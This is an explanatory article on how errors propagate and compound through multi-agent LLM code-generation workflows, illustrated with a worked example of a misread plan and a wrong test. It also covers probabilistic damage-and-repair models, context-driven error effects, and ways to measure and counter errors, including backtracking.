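# Error propagation in multi-agent LLM workflows and how backtracking counters it

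## How agents pass work to one another, and how a workflow can go back

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Each exchange is a call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the input text for a new call, known as its context, must include the task, earlier drafts and error messages. A single call can often turn a problem description into a short program. A multi-agent workflow splits the job across several calls with different roles, such as planning, programming and testing, and passes the output of one call to another.

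The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, applies it to software in which a language model is central to choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses a stricter definition, in which an agent is a model that directs its own process and use of tools, while a workflow runs models and tools along paths that a programmer set in advance. Research on code generation usually uses the word more loosely, for a language model with a role, its own context and sometimes tools such as a Python interpreter, which a workflow may call once or many times. The looser sense is the useful one for tracing errors, because an error can pass from one role to the next whether a programmer or a model chose the route. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) classifies teams by how the route is chosen, either as pipelines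 with a fixed sequence of roles or as teams in which a central orchestrator picks the next agent at each step.

### A team of four

*CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies what the agents in code-generation teams pass to one another. It describes these teams as typically going through planning, coding and refinement. A small pipeline of this kind needs four agents.

| Agent | Receives | Hands on |
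|---|---|---|
| Planner | the task and its sample tests | a plan in plain words |
| Programmer | the task, the sample tests and the plan | a Python function |
| Test writer | the task and the plan | new tests, each an input with the result to expect |
| Debugger | the task, the function, the new tests and the error messages from running them | a revised function |

Ordinary code, not a model, runs the tests before the debugger's turn. The plan, the first function and the tests are intermediate outputs, which one call produces and a later call uses.

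*QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a task from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The task asks for a function that removes the "first and last occurrence of a given character" from a string. In the three sample tests that come with it, removing "l" from "hello" should give "heo", removing "a" from "abcda" should give "bcd", and removing "P" from "PHP" should give "H".

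### One error on its way through

If the planner misreads the task and returns a plan to remove *all* occurrences of the character instead of only the first and last, the sample tests cannot expose the error. Each of the three strings contains the character exactly twice, so both plans give the same result. A string like "banana" would expose the error, because removing the first and last "a" gives "bnan", while removing every "a" gives "bnn".

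The programmer has both the task and the plan in its context. Suppose that it follows the task and writes a correct function:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    s = s.replace(ch, "", 1)      # drop the first occurrence
    i = s.rfind(ch)               # find the last one
    return s if i < 0 else s[:i] + s[i+1:]
```

The test writer follows the plan instead and adds a test that expects "bnn" from "banana". The input is sensible, but the expected result is wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also notes that a test can target the requested behaviour and still contain an incorrect expected result.

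Now the workflow runs the new test. The function returns "bnan", the test expects "bnn", and the debugger receives a failure report along with a request to fix the function. Nothing in the report marks the test as the faulty party. The debugger returns this:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")
```

The new program is shorter and tidier than the one it replaced, and it passes the new test and all three sample tests, but it is wrong. The workflow had a correct program halfway through the run and discarded it. Hu and colleagues built their system partly around the risk that incorrect tests can lead a debugging agent to break a correct program.

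*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information. In the example, the programmer rejected the plan's reading of the task, while the test writer adopted it. The debugger also had the task in its context and could have rejected the test.

The spread of an error also depends on what information each agent receives. In *MapCoder* (2024), an early team of agents for competitive programming, the coding agent gets the original problem as well as a plan, and the debugging agent relies on the sample inputs and outputs. No agent writes new tests, so none would have written the wrong test in the example. In *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025), the developer agent works from a design document, which an architect agent derived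 from a requirements document, while the tester starts from the task description itself. A misreading in the requirements would then tend to produce a wrong program and sound tests, the reverse of the "banana" case, unless feedback between the agents caught it first.

### Error, propagation, compounding

Dependability engineering had terms for this long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the supposed cause of an error. They stress that many errors never lead to a failure. For example, if the workflow had submitted the programmer's function as it stood, the plan would still have been wrong, but the user would never have noticed.

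An error propagates when it makes a later output wrong. The misreading propagated from the plan to the test, and from the test to the final program. In a simpler case from Lyu and colleagues, a task asks for a stable sort (one that leaves equal items in their original order), but the design specifies quicksort, which is not stable, and the code then implements quicksort.

Errors compound, rather than only propagate, when the chance or size of a failure grows with each step. In the "banana" run, one misreading reached two later outputs, which shows propagation but does not establish compounding. The failure would grow in size if more agents wrote documentation and other functions that relied on "remove all", so that fixing it meant changing five files instead of one. The chance of failure would grow if each extra debugging round made a wrong final program more likely. Such rounds are common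 (Shafin and colleagues allow up to three), but they also give agents more chances to repair a program that was already wrong. Whether the chance of failure grows therefore has to be calculated and measured for each workflow.

### Accepting and checking

The team of four used the accept-all rule, under which each intermediate output replaces the previous one without a check. The debugger's function replaced the programmer's simply because it came later.

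A check is any procedure that determines whether the workflow accepts an output. It can be a set of tests, a comparison between two independently written programs, or another model acting as reviewer. Anthropic describes programmatic checks, called "gates", between the steps of a chain of LLM calls.

Adding a check is not enough to catch the error in this example. If the check consists of the three sample tests and the new one, it inherits the planner's misreading, so it rejects the correct function and accepts the wrong one. Accepting a wrong output or a harmful revision is called a false accept. A reviewer that receives only the task and the function, and works out the result for "banana" itself, is more likely to catch the error, though it could also misread the task.

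An oracle would settle the matter. It is a source of right answers that the workflow can trust completely, such as a perfect test suite, but oracles are scarce. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* surveys how hard it is to tell a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Software testers often use the word "oracle" more loosely. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as useful but fallible tools, prone to misses (a faulty program passes) and false alarms (a sound program fails). The "bnn" test gave a false alarm on the first function and a miss on the second, so it was a bad check and not an oracle in the strict sense.

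The same difficulty affects the scores researchers use to compare workflows. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which a workflow's single submitted program passes the benchmark's evaluation tests. The more general pass@k allows k programs and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. On MBPP, as Hu and colleagues note, the evaluation tests are the same ones that the task displays, so the damaged function would count as a success. They also report results on one of the more extensive test sets for MBPP, but concede that no finite set covers every edge case.

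### Four responses to a bad revision

Suppose the workflow has a competent reviewer, which accepted the programmer's function and has just rejected the debugger's. The workflow can respond in several ways, which are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as "trying again".

**Retrying** means making the same call again with the same input. Model output usually varies between calls, so a retry can avoid a chance mistake. But the debugger would again receive a correct function, a wrong test and a report that blames the function. It could answer differently, but this input still makes the same answer likely.

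**Repairing forward** means keeping the latest version and asking for a correction to it. The debugger receives the "remove all" function with the reviewer's objection and edits that function. This may well work, and it is the natural choice when a revision is mostly good but contains one mistake. In the example, however, it uses another model call to recreate something the workflow already had. The wrong test also remains in place, so if the debugger does restore the correct behaviour, the next test run fails again. According to Hu and colleagues, repeated debugging can get stuck in a loop, settle on a version that no longer changes, or add new mistakes.

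**Reverting** means discarding the new version and keeping the last accepted one. This restores the programmer's function exactly, without any new model output. The answer is correct if the workflow then submits it, but if debugging continues, the unchanged test will report the same error and quite possibly lead to the same revision.

**Restarting** discards all progress and begins again from the original task. This removes the bad plan and the bad test, which reverting leaves in place, but it also discards the correct function and requires making all the calls again. The new planner would get the same task with the same three uninformative samples, so it could misread them in the same way.

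Backtracking means returning to an earlier point in the work and continuing differently from there, and reverting is its shortest form. The workflow could also go back further, to just before the test writer's turn, keep the function, and ask for new tests based only on the task. That would be better in the example because it removes the plan, which caused the damage. But someone or something would have to notice that the test was at fault, and the function's rejection doesn't show that.

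Rollback means restoring files, context and any other state to an earlier point, which is a separate step from deciding to go back. A checkpoint is a saved state to which the workflow can be rolled back. For the team of four, a rollback to the moment before the debugger's turn must restore the text of the function and remove the debugger's revision and reasoning from the context. Otherwise the next call will still have the argument for "remove all" in its context.

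Published systems use "restart" and "revert" loosely. In a QualityFlow restart, one agent uses the failed attempts to write a new explanation of the task, and the program generator then tries once more, so some of the history survives. If no later program passes the check, QualityFlow reverts to the first program and submits it, even though that program failed the check too. Hu and colleagues reason that the first program has had the least opportunity to accumulate errors.

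### The question

The programmer in the example would have submitted a correct function on its own, but the team made three further calls and submitted a wrong one. This also happens in real systems. Shafin and colleagues found that their full team scored below direct prompting of the same model for two of the three models they tried. *ChipMATE* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting two chip-design agents correct each other unchecked can do worse than using a single model.

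Under the accept-all rule, a team can lose the best work its members produced, because each further step may repair a wrong program or damage a right one, and the rule accepts either result. Going back lets a workflow keep the repairs and undo the damage, to the extent that its check can distinguish them. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how much damage the steps do and how good the check is.

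## Calculating when accepting every output lowers accuracy

Before running a workflow, a builder can roughly estimate how often it will fail. Suppose the workflow has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the result is correct only if every step succeeds. The whole workflow then succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.95 and 20 steps, this is about 0.36, so the workflow fails almost two times out of three.

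*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate drops below a chosen level s. For a success rate of one half, this gives 14 steps at p = 0.95 and 69 steps at p = 0.99. Raising per-step accuracy by four percentage points therefore allows tasks almost five times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that no later step repairs an earlier error, and that every step is needed for a correct result. The "banana" run violates the last assumption. The plan was wrong, but the programmer wrote a correct function from the task itself. Under p^n, the run would have been a failure from the first step.

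Language models also get past errors quite often within their own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors partway through a model's written reasoning and had the model continue. The model silently bypassed the error in 45.3% of cases and corrected it in 26.9%, and it reached the right answer in both cases. The other 27.8% of errors led to a wrong answer. These figures depend on how the continuations are classified (a rule-based count put the last one at 43.0%), and reasoning inside one model is not the same as messages between agents. Still, under either count most of the planted errors did not lead to a wrong answer, so p^n is probably too pessimistic wherever later steps have enough information to notice a mistake.

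The formula p^n describes fairly well how success falls with length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares several curves for the decline across 10,664 agent runs. A geometric curve, the shape p^n predicts, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success dropped more suddenly, with strong models staying near-perfect up to some critical length. For a workflow of that kind, a success rate measured on short tasks is almost useless for predicting success on long ones.

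### Adding repair

Under p^n, every added step makes things worse, so nobody would ever add a debugger. A more useful model includes repair. Let a(t) be the accuracy after t steps, meaning the share of problems for which the current program is correct. The next step has a damage rate d, the probability that it turns a correct program into a wrong one, and a repair rate r, the probability that it turns a wrong program into a correct one. Under the accept-all rule, the correct programs after the step are the correct ones that escaped damage plus the wrong ones that the step repaired:

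a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + (1 − a(t))r

In this illustrative example, which does not use experimental data, the first draft has an accuracy of 0.70 and each revision step has d = 0.25 and r = 0.20. Out of 100 problems, 70 start with a correct program and 30 with a wrong one. On average, the first revision damages 17.5 of the 70 correct programs and repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.585. A second revision lowers it to 0.522 and a third to 0.487.

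The losses get smaller because each round leaves fewer correct programs to damage and more wrong ones to repair. They stop when damage and repair balance, at d·a = r(1 − a). Solving for a gives the limit, r/(r + d), which is 0.444 in the example. Accepting another revision lowers accuracy whenever the current accuracy is above this limit, because d·a is then greater than r(1 − a).

The step breaks almost three times as many programs as it repairs, because the 25% damage rate applies to 70 programs and the 20% repair rate to only 30.

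The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With these rates, accuracy moves towards 0.444 whether 90% or 30% of a team's first drafts are correct, falling in the first case and rising in the second. The next table shows the effect of one revision, with the same d and r, on first drafts at four levels of accuracy. Its last column keeps r at 0.20 and gives the damage rate at which a revision would leave accuracy unchanged.

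| Accuracy of first draft | After one accepted revision | Change in points | Break-even damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.365 | +6.5 | 0.467 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | −2.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.70 | 0.585 | −11.5 | 0.086 |
| 0.90 | 0.695 | −20.5 | 0.022 |

If 90% of programs are already correct, a reviser that fixes a fifth of the wrong ones raises accuracy only if it breaks fewer than about one in 45 of the correct ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

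The table holds the rates fixed as the first draft improves, but in practice they would probably change somewhat. A stronger model may well do less damage when it revises, but its repair rate could also fall. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes an "error depth hypothesis", which says that stronger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain lie in the setup or logic and are harder to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek stalled at 20% after the first round. This comparison covers only a few older models and isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a builder who upgrades the programmer should measure d and r again.

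### How well the recursion predicts

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recursion for a single model that revises its own answers. They tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, a coding benchmark. They estimated both rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they artificially varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula predicts.

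This is good evidence that the recursion holds under the test's conditions, which were favourable to it. The same model received the same kind of request in every round, and its context held only the question and the latest answer. *MarkovScale* (2026) models repeated refinement in the same way, with only two states, correct and wrong, and describes this as a "deliberate coarse-grained abstraction". Such a model treats a program that is wrong because of a typo the same as one that is wrong because the task was misread, although the difference matters a lot to a debugger.

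Each agent in a multi-agent workflow has its own rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) treats self-revision as one operation among several and examines how the two rates depend on the operation and its inputs, and how they combine over a sequence of different operations. A simple calculation shows that the agents' order affects the final accuracy. Suppose that the reviser from the example works alongside a more careful one, with d = 0.02 and r = 0.20. If the careful agent goes last, accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.585 and then rises to 0.656. If it goes first, accuracy rises to 0.746 and then falls to 0.610, because the other reviser does more harm when it receives more correct programs.

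### Errors that breed further errors

Real workflows tend to keep a history. For example, a debugger in its third round often has the first two failed attempts in its context. If those attempts make the next mistake more likely, d rises or r falls during the run.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is trivial to do once. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption in p^n that p is constant.

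To test whether a longer context alone could explain this, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell consistently. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Removing old turns from the context reduced the effect, while telling models to re-check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because the re-checking filled up the context and introduced new mistakes.

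The effect vanished in the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because they generated each answer without referring back to earlier ones.

A debugger cannot ignore the earlier answer, because its job is to revise that answer. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues studied a situation much closer to this in *Contextual Drag* (2026). They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions attached, told the models to verify each solution first, and compared their accuracy with what they scored on the problems alone. They used only problems that their reference models had answered both rightly and wrongly. On 13 such problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a single wrong solution changed accuracy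 as follows.

| Model | Problem only | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost a few points here and none on some other problem sets. Smaller open models lost far more, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy slowly declined when it refined its own answers over several rounds, while majority voting over independent attempts improved it.

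The right-hand column gives the recursion's repair rate, the chance of a correct answer when the model starts from a wrong one, at least for these problems and for drafts that other models wrote. The middle column gives the chance of a correct answer from a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B is almost three times as likely to succeed from a clean start as from a wrong draft, which is a strong argument for sometimes discarding a bad draft instead of repairing it.

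Whether newer models still show the effect depends on the test. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own previous reply or as a suggestion from the user. They report performance drops of up to 38% on math problems about shapes and 40% on coding. The coding figure overstates the drop on an average problem, because each model was tested on 50 problems it had already failed once. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they gave the models no hint that anything was wrong, which may explain why capable models did so much worse. These results don't show how strong the effect is in models released later in 2026. For the models tested, "thinking" helps a good deal, but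 it still isn't safe to assume that r stays constant as failed attempts accumulate in the context.

### The half-life model and its critics

The most prominent argument for a constant failure rate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR ran AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long humans need for each. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of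 finishing a task that takes a human one day has a 25% chance of finishing one that takes two.

This has the same form as p^n, with the minutes a human would need for the task in place of the number of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If this is right, r is small in practice.

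If the failure rate is constant, as the half-life model assumes, the longest tasks on which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so agents do worse on short tasks than the model predicts. Ord dropped the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data allowed the failure rate to change over time. In that analysis, the estimated chance of failing in the next minute fell for every model the longer it had worked without failing, and it fell faster for humans.

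But a falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant success rate of 99% per step on half of its tasks and 80% per step on the other half. At the first step, 10.5% of runs fail. By the eleventh step, most runs of the hard tasks have already failed, and only about 3% of the remaining runs fail at that step. The agent appears to become more reliable only because most of the remaining tasks are easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kind fitted to these data, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. The same problem affects d and r. If some programs are fragile and others robust, the fragile ones break first and the measured damage rate falls from round to round, even if the debugger doesn't change.

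Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations, and Zhao finds that the results for some leading models point towards a rising failure rate. That conclusion assumes, however, that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap between chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

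These are small models on an artificial task, but in practice too, a success rate measured on a step in isolation may be too high for the same step inside a long workflow. Zhao also found that asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, brought the failure rate down to that of a short task. Doing this in a real workflow requires a verified intermediate value.

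### Several agents repeating one error

So far each step has had a single predecessor, but many agents read the output of several others, so the same error can reach one agent more than once. If a fifth agent in the "banana" run had written the documentation from the plan and the tests, it would have found "remove all" in both.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim on a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second has the first one's output in its context. Each upstream agent that repeats the claim has an independent probability β of getting the downstream agent to adopt it. The downstream agent avoids the error only if it resists every upstream agent, so its chance of adopting the claim is 1 minus the product of its chances of resisting each one. With β = 0.3, one upstream agent gives a 30% chance, two give 1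 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, and three give about 66%. If upstream agent j has adopted the claim only with probability s_j, its factor in the product is 1 − βs_j instead of 1 − β.

The model then runs over several rounds. An agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability δ per round, through self-correction or an outside check, and an agent that has not adopted it may do so by the formula above:

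s(t+1) = (1 − δ)s(t) + (1 − s(t)) × (chance of adoption)

An error that starts small tends to spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, a measure of how densely the agents feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, ρ is k. In a team of five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4, so with β = 0.3, βρ is 1.2. Since δ can't exceed 1, the error spreads at first even if agents drop it after one round.

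The condition is less useful for a one-way pipeline. Without feedback loops, ρ is zero and the condition is never met, but a misread plan can still reach every agent after the planner. The adoption formula is the one to use for such a pipeline.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with different team structures, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had adopted it. The decentralised team had the lowest β, but the error reached about 98% of its agents, compared with 92% in the layered team with the highest β. Evidently, being exposed to an error by many agents can matter more than how persuasive each exposure is.

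The formula's weakest assumption is independence. An agent that works out the answer for "banana" from the task will reject "remove all" no matter how many others repeat it, so the formula overstates the danger in that case. The formula could also understate the danger if agreement among several agents is itself persuasive.

### Independent agents and a hub

When agents make different mistakes, the structure of their team also affects how many errors reach the final output. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how things compose, to prove theorems about how multi-agent systems scale, including one on error amplification. Banu describes the theorems' predictions as qualitatively consistent with published benchmarks. Elementary probability is enough to derive a simple bound that compares agents working independently with agents that report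 to a hub, a central agent that inspects their work.

Suppose n agents each write one part of a program that needs every part, and each part is independently wrong with probability e. If nobody checks the parts, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is at most n·e. The team's error rate is therefore at most n times that of a single unchecked agent. If a hub catches each wrong part with probability c and has it corrected, the chance that a given part stays wrong falls to e(1 − c), and the team's error rate is at most n(1 − c) times that of a single unchecked agent.

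With five agents and e = 0.05, the unchecked team fails 22.6% of the time, about 4.5 times as often as one agent on one part. A hub that catches 60% of the errors lowers the team's failure rate to 9.6%, and a hub that catches 80% lowers it to 4.9%.

These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, that the hub is equally likely to catch each one, and that it never spoils a correct part. The last assumption is generous, because the hub is also an agent and has its own damage rate. If a hub that catches 80% of errors also has a 5% chance of ruining the whole program, the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. The bound also does not apply when the agents write competing versions of the same program and the workflow needs only one to be right, since extra agents can then make success more likely.

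The result would change again if the errors had a common cause. If all five agents work from the same misread plan, their parts may all be wrong yet fully consistent with one another. A hub that reads the same plan would then have little basis for rejecting them.

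## Measuring how errors travel through a workflow

To use the formulas above, a builder has to measure how often each agent damages correct work, how often it repairs wrong work, and how much of an upstream error reaches the final program. The easiest way to start is to score the program after every step. The builder can then count how many programs each step broke or fixed, plant a known error and follow it, and finally read the failed runs and label their causes. All of these measurements require tasks with trusted tests that the agents never see.

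### Scoring every step

Saving every version of the program and running the hidden tests on each one needs no extra model calls. Hu and colleagues did this for QualityFlow. In the "banana" run, these tests would have shown that the function was correct after the programmer's turn and wrong after the debugger's.

Plans and requirements documents can't be run, though, and their effect shows up only in later code. Researchers therefore usually remove the agent that writes the document and compare the final scores with and without it, a method known as ablation. Shafin and colleagues did this with their team of a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester, using 100 tasks from the ClassEval benchmark. Each task asks for a whole Python class, which counts as correct only if all its methods pass their tests.

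| Configuration | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no team | 35% | 46% | 21% |
| Full team | 21% | 32% | 22% |
| Team without requirements | 23% | 29% | 24% |
| Team without design | 21% | 31% | 29% |
| Team without testing | 22% | 19% | 17% |

The DeepSeek column is the most informative. The team without a testing stage scored 19%, against 46% for a direct prompt, and adding the testing stage raised the score to 32%. The documents seem to have caused the drop, and testing seems to have recovered about half of it. Leaving out only one of the two documents didn't help, so either one may be enough to cause most of the loss. Each configuration ran once per task and each percentage point represents a single class, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

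A final score can also hide large changes in opposite directions. With Claude, the full team scored one point higher than direct prompting, but the share of individual methods that passed their tests rose from 37% to 63%. The number of classes that failed at least once because the code used an undefined name fell from 51 of 100 to 3, while the number with a failed assertion, where a test gets the wrong result, rose from 27 to 58. Some of that rise may come from errors that the crashes had hidden, because a program that stops at an undefined name never reaches the assertion.

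### Whole teams against single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared final scores across 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising the agents and one of six benchmarks. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and the workflow simply joins their outputs. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct communication between agents. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same throughout.

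The best result was on financial analysis, where centralized teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631 (+80.8%). Agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, then combine their findings. The worst result was on PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, where independent teams lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.170 (−70.0%). Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent their budget dividing up work that a single agent finished in three turns. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

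On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real issues from GitHub, the single agent solved 52.2% and every kind of team did worse, from 51.1% for hybrid teams down to 44.4% for independent ones. Each configuration ran on only 20 issues, so the slightly lower scores of the hybrid and centralized teams could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues found that a team's benefit shrinks as the single agent gets better, and tends to turn negative once that agent solves about 45% of tasks. Of their findings, this one held up best in robustness checks. They attribute it to coordination overhead, which outweighs the little improvement still available. The damage-and-repair recursion would predict the same pattern, because a better first draft leaves more correct work to damage. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team also has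 less of it for reasoning, so a team can lose accuracy even if no error passes between its agents.

### Two figures called error amplification

Kim and colleagues report two measures of how much a team amplifies errors. The two measures differ by a factor of about four for centralized teams and almost fifteen for independent ones. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They report values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure, but the values calculated from their average success rates are slightly lower (third column).

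| Organisation | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

It would be easy to read the last column as saying that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. That is impossible at the level of tasks. The single agent fails 53.4% of them, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The trace-level figure measures something else, namely how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, which the researchers estimate from the tokens in the record of each run. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes.)

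The trace-level figure is hard to use for design decisions. Kim and colleagues assign one value to each kind of team and apply it to every benchmark. Once they account for other measures such as efficiency, its direct effect on success is not statistically significant. It is also unclear what the 17.2 measures, because their classification of errors lists no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents have nothing to coordinate. The task-level ratio is more useful to a builder who wants to know whether a team submits more wrong programs.

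Orchestrators and debates look better on a third measurement, the number of factual errors. Using checkers written for each domain, Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents examine one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Yet the centralized teams solved no more tasks overall, so fewer factual errors along the way don't guarantee a better final result, especially when checking draws on the same budget as the work.

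### Counting damage and repair

Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct before a debugging step and 70 are correct after it. The debugger may have left every program's correctness unchanged, or it may have fixed ten programs and broken ten others. A good check could help only in the second case, by keeping the ten repairs and rejecting the changes that broke the other ten.

To tell them apart, a builder records whether each task's program was correct before and after the step. The share of correct programs that the step broke estimates d, and the share of wrong programs that it fixed estimates r.

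Estimating these rates precisely takes many tasks. If 7 of 70 correct programs break, the estimate of d is 0.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.19. With a first-draft accuracy of 0.70 and r = 0.20, the break-even damage rate was 0.086, which lies inside that interval. A test on 100 tasks would therefore be too small to tell whether this debugger helps, even if r were known exactly.

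The two versions should also come from the same run. If a builder compares a programmer's solo runs with a separate set of team runs, ordinary variation between runs, which can be large, will look like damage and repair. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose the same faults in computer systems several times. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause in at least one run for 89% of the scenarios, but in most runs for only 74%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between these two figures was 32 percentage points.

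### A chain in which errors shrank

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tracked errors through chains of two or three agents that answered questions about ten topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and scored the answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning fewer unsupported claims. The score combines each claim's similarity to a set of reference facts with the verdict of a language model judge.

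The average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. These scores would have risen if errors always compounded.

Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers and classified the changes. Agents corrected a claim in 35.2% of cases and brought it closer to the facts in another 19.4%. They left a false claim in place in 21.3% and made one worse in 7.3%. They deleted a claim in 11.4%, and damaged or needlessly removed a correct one in 3.8%. Repair was therefore more common than damage, but the classification doesn't yield d and r because it leaves out the correct claims that stayed correct.

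Deletions lower the hallucination score, but they can also remove useful information. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell slightly over the three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement probably comes from a change of model. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score equals the first position's average, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third's, to six decimal places. The chains evidently always began with GPT-5.3, which had the highest hallucination score, and the longer ones always ended with LLaMA, which had the lowest. If LLaMA generally makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall even if LLaMA ignored everything the other agents had written.

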